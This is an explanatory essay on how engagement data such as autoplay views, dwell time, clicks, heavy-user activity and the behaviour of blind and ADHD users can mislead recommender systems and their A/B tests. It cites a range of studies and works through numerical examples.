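Netflix starts the next episode if the viewer does nothing for five seconds. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how this affects viewing among 76 moderate to heavy users in the United States, a randomly chosen half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Compared with the control group, and after adjusting for viewing over the previous six months, those who turned it off watched 21 minutes less a day, had sessions 17 minutes shorter, and left about 24 seconds more between episodes. The University of Chicago's *UChicago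 scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* gives the drop in session length as 18 minutes and quotes the view that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider why they came.

Some of the watch time Netflix logs therefore depends on a default setting. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that time people regretted, and the participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. Autoplay saves a little effort for viewers who would have pressed "next episode" anyway, but it also plays episodes to viewers who have fallen asleep, and those episodes are counted as evidence of their tastes.

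One partial remedy is to record how each play began. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment on Netflix, studied how much people relied on recommendations. It counted only the first play in each session, to exclude continued viewing, and separated plays that came from recommendations from those that came from searches, saved lists or continuing a title. Counting only first plays avoids crediting the recommender with autoplay, but it also excludes later films that users chose deliberately.

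The watch page can affect how many videos people see. In a user study, *WatchLens* (2026) kept the feed, the available videos and the interface the same and changed only how the watch page recommended further videos. The results suggested that this change affected how long people watched each video and whether they went on to another. A company that judged its feed by session length would credit the feed with some of the viewing that came from the watch page's recommendations.

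TikTok starts each video when it appears, without waiting for people to choose it, and people usually reject a video by swiping. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) write that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often have passive interfaces like this, which let people convey little. They think many of the problems are milder in search engines and online shops, where people make more of the decisions or express their intentions more clearly.

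*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth et al., 2024) examined 9.2 million recommendations from the viewing histories of 347 people. The participants left 55% of the videos before the end, mostly before the halfway point. The start of a video on TikTok is therefore very weak evidence of interest, and the recommender has to learn mainly from when people leave.

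Different measures of these viewings lead to different conclusions. After 80 days, participants were spending twice as long on TikTok each day, but the share of videos they finished had hardly changed. They liked more of the videos from accounts they followed, but finished more of the videos from accounts they didn't follow. They may have finished more of those videos because they were much more popular on TikTok generally.

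### Video length and reading time

Suppose someone finishes a 20-second clip and watches half of a ten-minute documentary. The documentary scores higher on watch time (300 seconds against 20), but the clip scores higher on completion (100% against 50%). Neither figure shows which one the person liked more. This distortion from video length is called duration bias. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites several attempts to correct it. One approach compares each viewing with other viewings of videos of about the same length. Another estimates how long the person would have kept watching if the video hadn't ended. If people really do get more from long videos, the first approach hides this by comparing long videos only with each other.

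Articles have the same problem. On WeChat Top Stories, an article recommender in the Chinese messaging app, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, found that rewarding raw dwell time would let long items and heavy users dominate the training. They replaced the number of seconds, T, with a value that levels off:

value = 2.319 / (1 + e^(−(T − 15)/20)) − 0.744

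A 15-second read has a value of 0.42, a one-minute read 1.35, and any read longer than about 200 seconds 1.57. An extra 14 seconds adds 0.39 to the value of a 1-second read but almost nothing to that of a 601-second read.

They also stopped treating every click as a positive example and counted only "valid reads", which normally last more than 15 seconds. A shorter read also counted if the person had clicked fewer than seven items that week, or if it was not among the shortest tenth of reads for that item. These exceptions kept light users and short articles in the data, though reads under five seconds never counted. In a week-long A/B test on nearly 5 million people, the click-through rate rose by 2.6% and dwell time fell.

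The 15-second threshold is one standard deviation below the mean of the logarithms of reading times, so it identifies unusually short reads. Those readers can still be satisfied, since some articles answer a question in the first line. Xie and colleagues also assume that the same dwell time means roughly the same thing for everyone, because it takes the same amount of time from each person. But a slow reader, or someone using a screen reader, may need a minute for an article that another person finishes in 15 seconds.

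### Devices, connections and hidden buttons

In the autoplay experiment, 92% of participants usually watched Netflix on a television, but they could turn autoplay off only in a web browser. Leaving it on is therefore poor evidence that people want it. Participants also shared their accounts with about two other people on average and watched alone only about half the time. When a family chooses a film together, the service logs it under one account, though it may have been nobody's first choice.

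The device also affects what users do and what the system can record. A desktop computer can log pointer movements, a television remote makes typing a search slow, and a phone shows only a few items at once. People using a voice assistant have to hear the first suggestion before the second, so position probably matters even more. A voice assistant also has no scrolling or hovering to log.

A poor connection can make a viewer look uninterested. *Should I stay or should I go* (2019) compared YouTube sessions with and without playback problems. When the picture quality dropped or the video stopped to load, people abandoned more videos and watched a smaller share of them. The study is observational, but its findings fit common experience. Unless engineers record these interruptions and allow for them, a person who stops watching because of a bad connection on a train will appear to dislike the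 video.

Accidental taps are harder to count. In a survey by Zou and colleagues, 43% of respondents complained that incidental behaviour had seriously distorted their recommendations. Incidental behaviour includes clicks made out of curiosity as well as accidental taps, so the figure doesn't measure how many taps were accidental.

People also need a way to reject recommendations. On the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (RedNote), the "Not interested" option appears only after a long press on a post. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Xiaohongshu and similar apps, most aged 18 to 25. Of these, 21 had used the option. Some thought it had little effect. One avoided it because she thought a post that many people marked might not reach those who needed it. Twelve had stopped using an app for a while, or moved to another, when they tired of its recommendations,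 and a recommender can easily miss that sign of dissatisfaction.

This complicates negative weights like those on X. A recommender's predictions of taps on "not interested" depend on how easily people find the button as well as how much they dislike the post. If designers moved the button from a menu to the front of every post, taps would probably increase, and the old weight would have a much larger effect on the ranking even though nobody's tastes had changed.

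### Deliberate signalling

People who can't find or don't trust the right button can try to steer the feed through their ordinary behaviour. Of the people Li and colleagues interviewed, 20 ignored or swiped past posts on purpose, 19 ran searches to change what the app recommended, 14 clicked on purpose and 4 lingered on purpose. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, and give the example of a student who skips videos she usually enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. Her log would look as if she had lost interest in them.

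Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour to what they think an algorithm tracks. They analysed data from 657 people who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The songs were chosen at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect which songs came next. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest neither message. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second group 6.4.

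Participants may have been partly doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But people who were told about listening time also gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. They seem to have inferred that likes now mattered less. The evidence that people adjusted their listening time was weaker. Average listening time did not differ significantly between these groups, and the apparent increase in how much it varied from song to song was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

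Cen and colleagues also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They gave up some listening to get better suggestions later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants reported trying to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

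Recommender engineers usually assume that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that recommended it. Suppose a cat video is worth 2 to someone now, but she expects that watching it will replace her next five recommendations, worth 1 each, with cat videos worth 0.4 each. She would gain 2 by watching but lose 3 afterwards, so she skips it. On an app that ignored her history, she would watch it. As Cen and colleagues point out, data collected under one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would do under another. Publishing the weights can change behaviour too. Anyone who learns that X gives a copied link 40 times the weight of a like has a reason to copy links they never intend to send.

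Deliberate signals can be better evidence than unguarded behaviour, since the person is trying to communicate a preference. If the recommender shows her fewer cats after she skips the cat video, it has done what she wanted. But it can't distinguish her skip from one by someone who hates cats, and it should respond to the two differently. A short experiment with a music player can't show how much of a commercial platform's log consists of deliberate signals.

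### Unwanted engagement and denoising

People also spend time on things they turn out not to want. Zou and colleagues define hesitation as being unsure about a recommendation and putting effort into deciding, and tolerance as carrying on with something despite realising that it isn't interesting. A log that counts clicks records both as success. In one of their surveys, 94% of 5,556 respondents had hesitated over a recommendation. In the other, 59% of 2,879 had felt frustrated, or that they had wasted their time, after exploring something and losing interest. They recruited respondents through a website for software developers and asked yes-or-no questions that described the experience, so the figures are better evidence that many people have these experiences than of how often they have them.

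A team changed what counted as a positive example on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. Any click had counted before, but now the person also had to watch a larger share of the video than their own average. In one test, the team treated clicks followed by shorter viewing as negative examples. In another, it treated them as weak positives, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's average. Each experimental group had 80,000 users. Over seven days, next-day retention rose by 0.67% and 0.36% in the two tests, but dwell time fell, so a company that judged the change by dwell time alone would have rejected it.

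The rule is still crude. Someone who enjoyed every video would almost always watch some for less than their average, and the system would count those as unwanted. People also tend to finish a smaller share of long videos, which reintroduces duration bias. The tests measured retention rather than whether people felt they had wasted less time.

In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) tried to remove misleading interactions using only the interaction data. They noticed that early in training, a model makes larger errors on items that people chose and then disliked than on items they chose and liked. A disliked purchase tends to resemble the things a person never buys, so the model is slower to learn it. Their method ignores the interactions with the largest errors, starting with none and gradually raising the share to a fixed limit.

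They tested it on book purchases, restaurant reviews and news clicks, and counted an interaction as noise if the user rated the item below 3 out of 5 or spent less than ten seconds on the news article. The method improved the accuracy of three models on a test set without this noise by an average of 5% to 13%. With one of the models, it discarded nearly half of the noisy book purchases, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were noise, and people had been happy with the rest. That was still about twice as precise as discarding purchases at random.

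The trade is worthwhile if the aim is average accuracy. But the method discards whatever is hard to predict, which presumably includes unusual tastes. If someone who usually reads only crime novels buys one book of poems and loves it, the method may discard the purchase as a mistake.

Regular errors cause the opposite problem. If autoplay adds an episode every evening, or a slow connection cuts short every long video, the model will easily learn the pattern and the method will keep the errors. Wang and colleagues assume that noise is a minority of the data. By their own ten-second rule, 59% of the news clicks were noise, and the method helped least on the news data.

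The method improved accuracy for both active and less active users. But Wang and colleagues had already removed people with extremely few interactions from the data, and a single stray click makes up a larger share of those people's records than of anyone else's.

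## How frequent users outweigh everyone else

A stray click can distort a quiet person's own profile, but it has little effect on the model that everyone shares, because that model learns mostly from people who click a lot. In training, engineers usually minimise a loss, which is the total of the model's errors over all the logged events:

total loss = Σ (error on each event)

A person with 1,000 events contributes 500 times as many terms to this sum as a person with two. When the model can't fit everybody, it reduces the loss most by fitting heavy users, the people who produce far more logged events than most. Take an invented service with 1,000 users:

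| Group | Users | Events each | Total events | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 61% |
| Regular | 90 | 50 | 4,500 | 28% |
| Quiet | 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 11% |

The heaviest 1% of users supply 61% of the events. Suppose these heavy users choose a short clip over a long video 80% of the time, regular users 50% and quiet users 20%. Across all events, people choose clips 65% of the time, so a model that had to give everyone the same ranking would put clips first. If each person counted equally, the figure would be 23%, and the model would put long videos first.

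Personalisation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A typical recommender learns a separate list of numbers for each person, but the list that describes an item is the same for everyone. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) explains how active people come to dominate the item lists. If two people have similar tastes, training moves both their lists in the same direction, but the more active person's numbers grow larger, and larger numbers cause larger adjustments to the item lists. The paper proposes rescaling every person's list to the same overall magnitude during training.

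Metrics have the same weakness. Suppose a redesign raises the heavy users' activity by 10% and cuts the quiet users' activity by 20%. The heavy users produce 1,000 more events and the quiet users 360 fewer, so the total rises from 16,300 to 16,940, a gain of 3.9%. Reporting events per user doesn't help, because dividing both totals by the same 1,000 people gives the same gain. The result changes only if the company works out each person's percentage change and then takes the average:

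(10 × 10% + 90 × 0% − 900 × 20%) / 1,000 = −17.9%

This average is sensitive to chance changes among infrequent users. Someone who goes from two events to one counts as a 50% fall, even if the change is random, so a company needs many such users to measure the average reliably.

### Changing the weights in training

Engineers can choose how much a person's activity counts. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, use a formula that covers the whole range. In simplified form, it is:

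total loss = Σ nᵘ^α × (average error on user u's events)

Here nᵘ is the number of events from user u. Every event counts equally when α = 1, and every user counts equally when α = 0. In the invented service, the heavy users have 61% of the influence at α = 1, 14% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0, while the quiet users' share rises from 11% to 57% to 90%.

Two common implementations of the same training method are at opposite ends of this range. One counts people equally and the other counts events equally, so a team may make this choice just by picking a piece of software. Liu, Weis and colleagues compared the two on records of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. Counting people equally gave more accurate recommendations for the check-ins, while counting events equally did better for the books. The differences were small for the businesses.

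According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), YouTube's engineers weighted users equally by taking a fixed number of training examples from each, so that a small group of very active people couldn't dominate the loss, and this improved results with live users.

As a compromise, *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) gives each user a weight of 1/log(a × n + 1), where n is the number of items the user has interacted with and a is a tunable constant. If a is 1 and each event in the invented service counts in proportion to this weight, the heavy users' influence falls from 61% to 34%.

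### Heavy users in short A/B tests

Frequent visitors are also more likely to be included in an experiment. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and about two thirds of them are daily visitors, even though daily visitors are only half of all users.

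The bias arises when a company divides the total effect of a change by the number of people who visited during the test. This count omits people who would have visited later, so the effect per user comes out too large. Wang and colleagues model each person as having a fixed daily probability of visiting, and show that when a site has many very occasional users, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. For example, if the probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, a test of k days gives an estimate (k + 1)/k times the true effect, which is 14% too high after one week and 7% too high after two.

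Their correction uses the way the bias shrinks over time:

corrected effect = k × (estimate from k days) − (k − 1) × (estimate from k − 1 days)

If the true effect is 1, the estimate in this example is 15/14 after 14 days and 14/13 after 13 days. The corrected effect is 15 − 14 = 1. To reduce noise, Wang and colleagues leave out each day in turn and average the estimates. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.002. When they added a novelty effect, which the model doesn't allow for, the errors were 0.037 and 0.013. They also report that the correction brought the results of short tests closer to those of long ones on several real datasets.

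The correction solves a narrower problem than the one in the hypothetical redesign. It recovers the average daily effect over all users, counting each day a person stays away as zero, so someone who visits daily still contributes far more to the average than someone who visits monthly. A company that applied the correction to the redesign would still report a gain.

It also assumes that users don't affect each other and that the change being tested doesn't alter how often they visit. These assumptions suit search engines better than social feeds. Wang and colleagues say the first could fail on social media. They say most experiments meet the second, and suggest checking it by comparing the number of active days in the two groups.

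### Lurkers and the 90-9-1 rule

A lurker reads or watches but rarely likes, replies or posts. According to the 90-9-1 rule, a popular rule of thumb, 90% of an online community are lurkers, 9% contribute a little, and 1% produce most of the content. In *A lurking bias*, Vuorio and Horne cite the rule as a reason to doubt that active users represent the wider world. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) cautions that the percentages may not be exact.

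The measured share of users who contribute varies widely. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* reports that 49% of adult social media users in the UK actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. That is far more than 10%, though a survey that asks whether people ever post will find more contributors than a count of one community's members. In a four-week experiment by researchers in Germany and the United States, 520 Americans joined private Reddit groups to discuss politics. Y94's *Study finds a small minority dominates online political debates* (2025) reports that 331 of them (64%) posted at least once, but a handful wrote most of the 5,819 comments. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* reports that the participants knew researchers were observing them, and this may have encouraged some to speak.

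Even among people who take part, a small share often produces much of the activity. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of Facebook comments, cites an earlier finding that the most prolific 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of comments and the top 10% wrote 66.8%. The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* describes research by Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis on 52 million Facebook users. The most active 3% produced 52% of the likes, shares, reactions and comments, the interactions that Facebook gave points to.

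Frequent users don't dominate every service. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that around half of each day's posts on a Reddit forum about the chatbot came from people who had never posted there before. Of the 89,346 people who posted, only 32 did so more than 50 times. An engineer who assumed the 90-9-1 rule there would correct for a small dominant group that didn't exist. Each service has to measure how activity is distributed among its own users, separately for each action, since people who never post may still watch for hours.

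Lurkers leave data mostly as clicks and dwell time. On X, the model predicts few replies from a lurker, so these weaker signals largely determine the order of the lurker's feed. Its predictions about which posts attract replies are still based on people who reply. If a company judges a new ranker by the number of comments, lurkers have almost no influence on the decision.

Engineers also can't treat silence as dislike or indifference. *Estimating Topic Exposure for Under-Represented Users on Social Media* (Karami, Mosallanezhad et al., 2022) lists several reasons why people don't respond to a post they have seen. They may fear isolation if they voice an opinion on a sensitive subject, or they may doubt that the post is true. Others have no need to post, one of the main reasons given in research on lurkers. In the Reddit experiment, quiet participants rated the discussions as more toxic than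 active participants did. If that holds on large platforms, a feed that rewards replies may promote the discussions that keep many people quiet.

People who see only the active minority can also misjudge what everyone else thinks. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a paper that proposes showing view counts beside share counts, so that users can see how many people read a post without sharing it. This could help users judge how representative the sharers are, but it wouldn't change what the ranker learns.

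### People who leave

Some users who engage little eventually stop using the service. People who leave stop producing data, so later versions of the model learn only from those who stayed, which is a form of survivorship bias.

Suppose a feed has 500 users who enjoy heated arguments and reply to 30% of them, and 500 who dislike them and reply to 5%. If each user sees the same number of arguments, the overall reply rate is 17.5%. Suppose half of the second group then leaves because of the arguments. The reply rate among the remaining 750 users rises to 21.7%, although nobody's tastes have changed. A model trained on the new data will predict a higher reply rate for arguments, show more of them and perhaps drive away more of the people who dislike them.

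Common metrics can make such a loss look like success. If all 900 quiet users left the invented service, an 18% rise in the heavy users' activity would replace every lost event. Events per user would rise from 16.3 to 163.

An A/B test can detect departures if the company compares everyone it assigned to each version and counts those who leave as inactive. Comparing only the people who are still active at the end undoes the random assignment, since one version may have driven away its least satisfied users. Measuring retention would also reveal the loss, but only if the test runs long enough for people to leave. People who left before the test began are missing from both groups, so the test data cannot show how they would have reacted.

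### Recommendation quality by activity level

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5% of users with the rest in Amazon review data on beauty, grocery and health products. They measured quality with NDCG, a score out of 100 that is higher when items a person chose appear near the top of the list. For groceries, one neural network scored 68.3 for the active users and 36.1 for everyone else. The other recommenders they tested also served active users better.

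Part of this gap may come from the test, because active users have more purchases for the researchers to hide and the model to find, which makes it easier to get some right. The effect is clearest in the team's other score, F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are correct with the share of hidden items found. With ten recommendations, a user with one hidden purchase can score at most about 18 out of 100, even if the model finds it. On the grocery data, active users averaged 36.0 and the others averaged 12.5.

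A test with one hidden item per person avoids this problem. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used such a test on three other datasets in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*. The same type of neural network still did better for active users, but the gaps were smaller. On the same scale, it scored 41 against 37 on Epinions, a product review site, 61 against 54 on film ratings, and 45 against 34 on check-ins from the location-sharing service Gowalla.

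Recommenders do not always work better for frequent users. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) tested six recommenders on eight datasets in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*. On data from the music service Last.fm, two of the six did slightly better for less active users. When they instead grouped users by how many popular items each had consumed, all six did better for those who had consumed the most. How much someone uses a service may therefore matter less than whether their tastes are common.

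To reduce the gap, Li and colleagues reordered the recommendations. Their method picks the lists with the highest total predicted score while keeping the difference in quality between the two groups below a set limit. On the grocery data, the less active users' score rose from 36.1 to 39.2 and the active users' fell from 68.3 to 50.0. The overall average improved slightly because the less active group is much larger, but the gap narrowed mostly because active users got worse lists.

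Rahmani and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assume it is known which items are relevant, but a live service can only estimate this. When they repeated the test using estimates, the gap still shrank by 42% on average, and overall accuracy rose by about 4%. The benefit was smallest on the Amazon data, where people had the fewest interactions.

Liu, Han and colleagues change the training instead. Their method matches each less active user with similar active users and makes their lists of numbers more similar. When they reran it on the Gowalla data, the less active users' score rose from 34 to 41 and the active users' fell from 45 to 41. This was a much better trade-off than reordering gave on the grocery data, though the team was testing its own method. The method also assumes that less active users want what similar active users want, and the only evidence for that is the few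 choices recorded for them.

Averages also hide differences among quiet users. In *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations*, Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that only some of these users get poor recommendations. They looked for people with unusually few ratings for whom a recommender did no better than chance, and had a large language model rank items for them instead. This cut the number of badly served users by about 12%. However, the researchers identified these people using ratings hidden from the recommender, while a live service would have to find them without knowing their future choices.

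### Newcomers

Newcomers are the extreme case, because the recommender has no history to learn from at first. A common fallback is to show them the most popular items, but popularity counts mostly reflect the most active users. Among the six recommenders that Rahmani and colleagues tested, the one that recommended popular items had the largest average gap in scores between active and less active users. On Epinions, it scored about twice as high for active users as for the rest.

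A newcomer's first clicks come from the popular items the recommender shows, and those clicks are most of the data it has about that person. Someone who wants chamber music but sees only pop songs will look like a pop fan. Language models may help here because they already contain information about the items. Kaur and colleagues cite research in which language models performed well with histories of only a few items but worse as the histories grew, while a conventional recommender improved. A service could use a language model for the first few visits and then switch to a conventional recommender.

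### Shared accounts and children

All these methods treat each account as one person, although several people may share it, as in the Netflix autoplay experiment. The most active member of a household then outweighs the others, just as heavy users outweigh lighter users across a whole service. If in a week a parent watches two thrillers and a child watches 40 cartoons on the same profile, cartoons make up 95% of the history. The parent will see mostly cartoons, and the child may see thrillers meant for adults.

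Giving every account equal weight in training would not weight people equally. A family of four sharing one account would count once, and a person who keeps separate accounts for different moods would count several times. Separate profiles help if people remember to switch between them. Time of day and device also give clues about who is watching, but these can mislead because a parent may also watch cartoons in the afternoon.

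A child who uses an adult's account creates a more serious error, because the service has the wrong age as well as the wrong tastes. Age-based limits, such as a filter on violent videos, won't apply. The child's long sessions also count as adult behaviour when the company evaluates its recommendations, so a check of how the service affects children would miss them.

### The case for giving heavy users more weight

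A company can argue that heavy users deserve their influence. On a service that sells advertising, someone who opens the app fifty times a day sees more ads than someone who opens it twice a month. Heavy users also provide better evidence of their tastes, since a thousand choices reveal more than two.

Liu, Weis and colleagues trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, added data from one type of user, and measured how much the recommendations improved for the original fifth. On all three datasets, the most useful data came from people with above-average activity and a preference for less popular items. It helped users in general, including those with mainstream tastes. Data from less active users with mainstream tastes often helped least.

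The comparison is per person, though, and an active person in these datasets adds three or four times as many events as a quiet one, so some of the benefit comes from having more data. Active people with mainstream tastes helped less despite supplying nearly as many events, which suggests that variety matters as well as volume.

The commercial argument depends on how a service earns money. A subscriber who watches two films a month pays the same fee as one on the same plan who watches every night, and may be more likely to cancel. A service also has the most room to grow among occasional users, which may be why Pinterest studied them when looking for behaviour that precedes more frequent visits.

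A company may value heavy users highly, but it has no reason to let the number of events set their weight. In the hypothetical redesign, where heavy users gained 10% and quiet users lost 20%, the average change would be zero only if each heavy user counted 180 times as much as anyone else. Adding up events gives each heavy user 500 times the weight of a quiet user, though no one decided they were worth that much.

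## Disabled and neurodivergent users in engagement data

Giving each person the same influence doesn't help someone whose own record is misleading. Engagement data can fail disabled people in three ways. They may be unable to perform an action because a control doesn't work with their equipment. They may perform it for reasons the recommender's designers didn't anticipate. Or the recommender may correctly treat the action as a sign of interest, yet leave them worse off than it leaves others.

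Most of the research is about blind people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which affects attention and impulse control. ADHD and autism are forms of neurodivergence, which means thinking and perceiving differently from most people.

### Controls that people cannot use

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud and that they operate mainly from the keyboard. It can announce only what a page's code exposes. *Designing AI for Real Users* (2026), a paper on online shops, reports that shops often convey labels such as "recommended" and "limited time" only through colour and layout. It cites audits of chat and recommendation widgets that found missing labels in the code, poor control over which item the keyboard acts on, and content that changed unannounced.

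When someone can't operate a button, the log looks the same as if they hadn't wanted to press it. A recommender that trains on the absence of an action, as LinkedIn's does, then learns that the person is indifferent. Engineers could represent the problem by adding a third factor to the examination model, which assumes that anyone who looks at a relevant item can click it:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant) × P(able to use the control)

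Suppose two people always look at a post, and each would click it with probability 0.2 if the button worked. If the button always works for one of them and works a quarter of the time for the other, their click rates are 0.2 and 0.05. Engineers could correct the second rate by dividing it by 0.25, but they would have to know that figure, and they couldn't make this correction for someone whose button never works, because that person has no recorded clicks.

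Missing rejections can be as misleading as missing likes. On Xiaohongshu, people have to press and hold a post to find "Not interested". Someone with a tremor, or someone who uses a switch control (one or a few large buttons instead of the touchscreen), may be unable to do that. Their log would then contain no rejections, just like the log of a satisfied user.

Labels that a screen reader can't announce also change what a click means. A sighted shopper may click a product because of its "popular" badge, while a blind shopper clicks the same product without knowing the badge exists. *Designing AI for Real Users* describes such hidden cues as coercion. That seems too strong for a badge, since a shopper who never hears "limited time" also escapes the pressure to hurry. The word fits the order of the products better, because the order also affects blind shoppers, who get no explanation for it.

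*Toward More Inclusive Recommender Systems* (Hersh and Leporini, 2025) reports an online survey of 26 blind, partially sighted and autistic people about their use of recommenders. Relatively few said they used them. Respondents described accessibility barriers, sensory problems and a lack of trust, and did not find current systems very useful. Few had ever helped design a product or system. Since most large shops and feeds have a recommender, some respondents may have used one without recognising it. If the others do avoid recommenders, companies have little data from them, partly because of problems with the products. The survey was a pilot, too small to show how common each problem is. Blind and autistic people may also avoid recommenders for different reasons.

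### Actions that mean something else

A screen reader speaking 300 words a minute takes 12 seconds to read a 60-word post aloud, while a sighted reader may dismiss it in two. Even if neither person wanted the post, a recommender that treats dwell time as interest would record six times as much interest from the listener.

Ten extra seconds on every post wouldn't change the order of the listener's own feed, because every post would gain equally. But listening time also depends on the length of the post. The table adds a 180-word post, on the assumption that the sighted reader reads 240 words a minute when interested and the listener hears every post to the end.

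| Post | Sighted reader | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words, rejected | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 60 words, enjoyed | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 180 words, rejected | 2 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 180 words, enjoyed | 45 seconds | 36 seconds |

The sighted reader's dwell time distinguishes posts they enjoyed from posts they rejected, but the listener's measures only length, so a long post the listener rejected looks better than a short one they enjoyed. At X's August weight of 0.004 per second, an extra 24 predicted seconds raises a post's score as much as a 19-percentage-point increase in the probability of a like.

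A fixed threshold can also count an abandoned article as read. On WeChat, a "valid read" normally lasts more than 15 seconds. Someone who listens to the first 100 words of an article and gives up has spent 20 seconds, which is enough to count as a valid read. A listener spends more of that time finding out what the item is, so Xie and colleagues' assumption that a given dwell time means much the same for everyone may fail here.

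This error is possible but has not been measured. Screen reader users can skip posts too, and one who moves on after 20 words has spent only four seconds. The size of the error also depends on whether the app starts timing a post when it scrolls into view or when the screen reader reaches it. If the screen reader moves through posts without scrolling the visible page, the app might credit the time to the wrong post. X's published weight doesn't specify when X starts and stops timing a post. Platform engineers or outside testers would need to check how each app logs dwell time under a screen reader to establish whether the error occurs.

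Keystroke records show how much a blind person's activity can vary for reasons unrelated to interest. Prakash, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Behavioral Analysis of Online Shopping Patterns for Blind Users*, followed 25 experienced screen-reader users for three months. Each participant shopped on one website they knew well and five they didn't, with an imaginary $500 in total to spend as they liked. All the websites had passed a basic accessibility check.

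| Average | Familiar pages | Unfamiliar pages |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| Page elements visited | 41 | 99 |
| Returns to the same element | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Failed keyboard shortcuts per session | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Entropy of shortcut use | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Thirteen participants reported extra mental effort and disorientation on unfamiliar websites, and one described going back to the same buttons and headings for fear of having missed something. When they got lost, 17 preferred to start again from the top of the page, which takes them past the first items again. A shop that measured interest by time on the page or by the number of elements visited would still conclude that people were far more interested in the unfamiliar shops.

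Entropy measures how unpredictable a person's choice of shortcut is. If pᵢ is the share of key presses that go to shortcut i, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An entropy of 1.21 is equivalent to dividing key presses evenly among about 2.3 shortcuts, and 2.51 to dividing them among about 5.7. People therefore relied on two or three favourite shortcuts on familiar pages and tried one key after another on unfamiliar ones. A recommender could in principle use this difference to tell searching from interest. But Prakash and colleagues recorded the keys with software on the participants' own computers, including a screen-reader add-on, and a shop doesn't have that access.

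The study had no sighted group for comparison, and sighted people also take longer on a shopping site they don't know. Prakash and colleagues do cite earlier research in which blind people spent roughly twice as long as sighted people looking for information on shopping sites. They also describe recommenders that learn from small actions such as scrolling, hovering and pausing. Long periods without mouse movement can be a sign that a sighted person knows a page well, but someone who uses only the keyboard won't move the mouse even on a page they have never visited.

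A customer's choice of shop can also be misleading. Six participants avoided unfamiliar websites altogether, and one of them asks other people to find the best deal. A shop would record these customers' regular visits as loyalty, although they stay partly to avoid learning another layout. Eighteen participants usually knew what they wanted before they started and browsed little. One buys clothes in a nearby store because they need to check the fit. A low click rate on recommended clothes would be accurate for this person, but it would not show what clothes they like.

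For people with ADHD, leaving a video early can be just as ambiguous. *FocusView* (Zhu, Chen and Zhao, 2025) examined more than 7,000 comments under YouTube and TikTok videos about ADHD to find those by people who indicated that they had it. Some of these people wanted the information but lost track of it because of background music, animated overlays or large captions. One described staring blankly at an advertisement in the middle of a video and then no longer caring about the video. Others coped with slow videos by speeding them up. If someone watches all of a ten-minute video at double speed, a recommender that counts real time would record only five minutes of watching.

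Zhu and colleagues then built a tool that removes distracting elements from informational videos, and 12 people with ADHD found the videos significantly easier to watch with it. This supports the idea that presentation drove some viewers away more than topic did. Some participants found background music distracting while others found that it helped them stay alert, so the result doesn't give recommenders a simple rule. The comments in the study were the platform's top 20 under each video, so popular complaints were more likely to be included.

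### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

*Quantifying the Engagement Trap* (Lex, 2026) compared the experiences of 302 short-video platform users with and without ADHD. Both groups found the recommendations similarly relevant, but participants with ADHD reported significantly more regret after watching, more emotional distress and more "time blindness". Members of online ADHD communities use this term for difficulty in perceiving, estimating and tracking time (*r/ADHD*, 2026).

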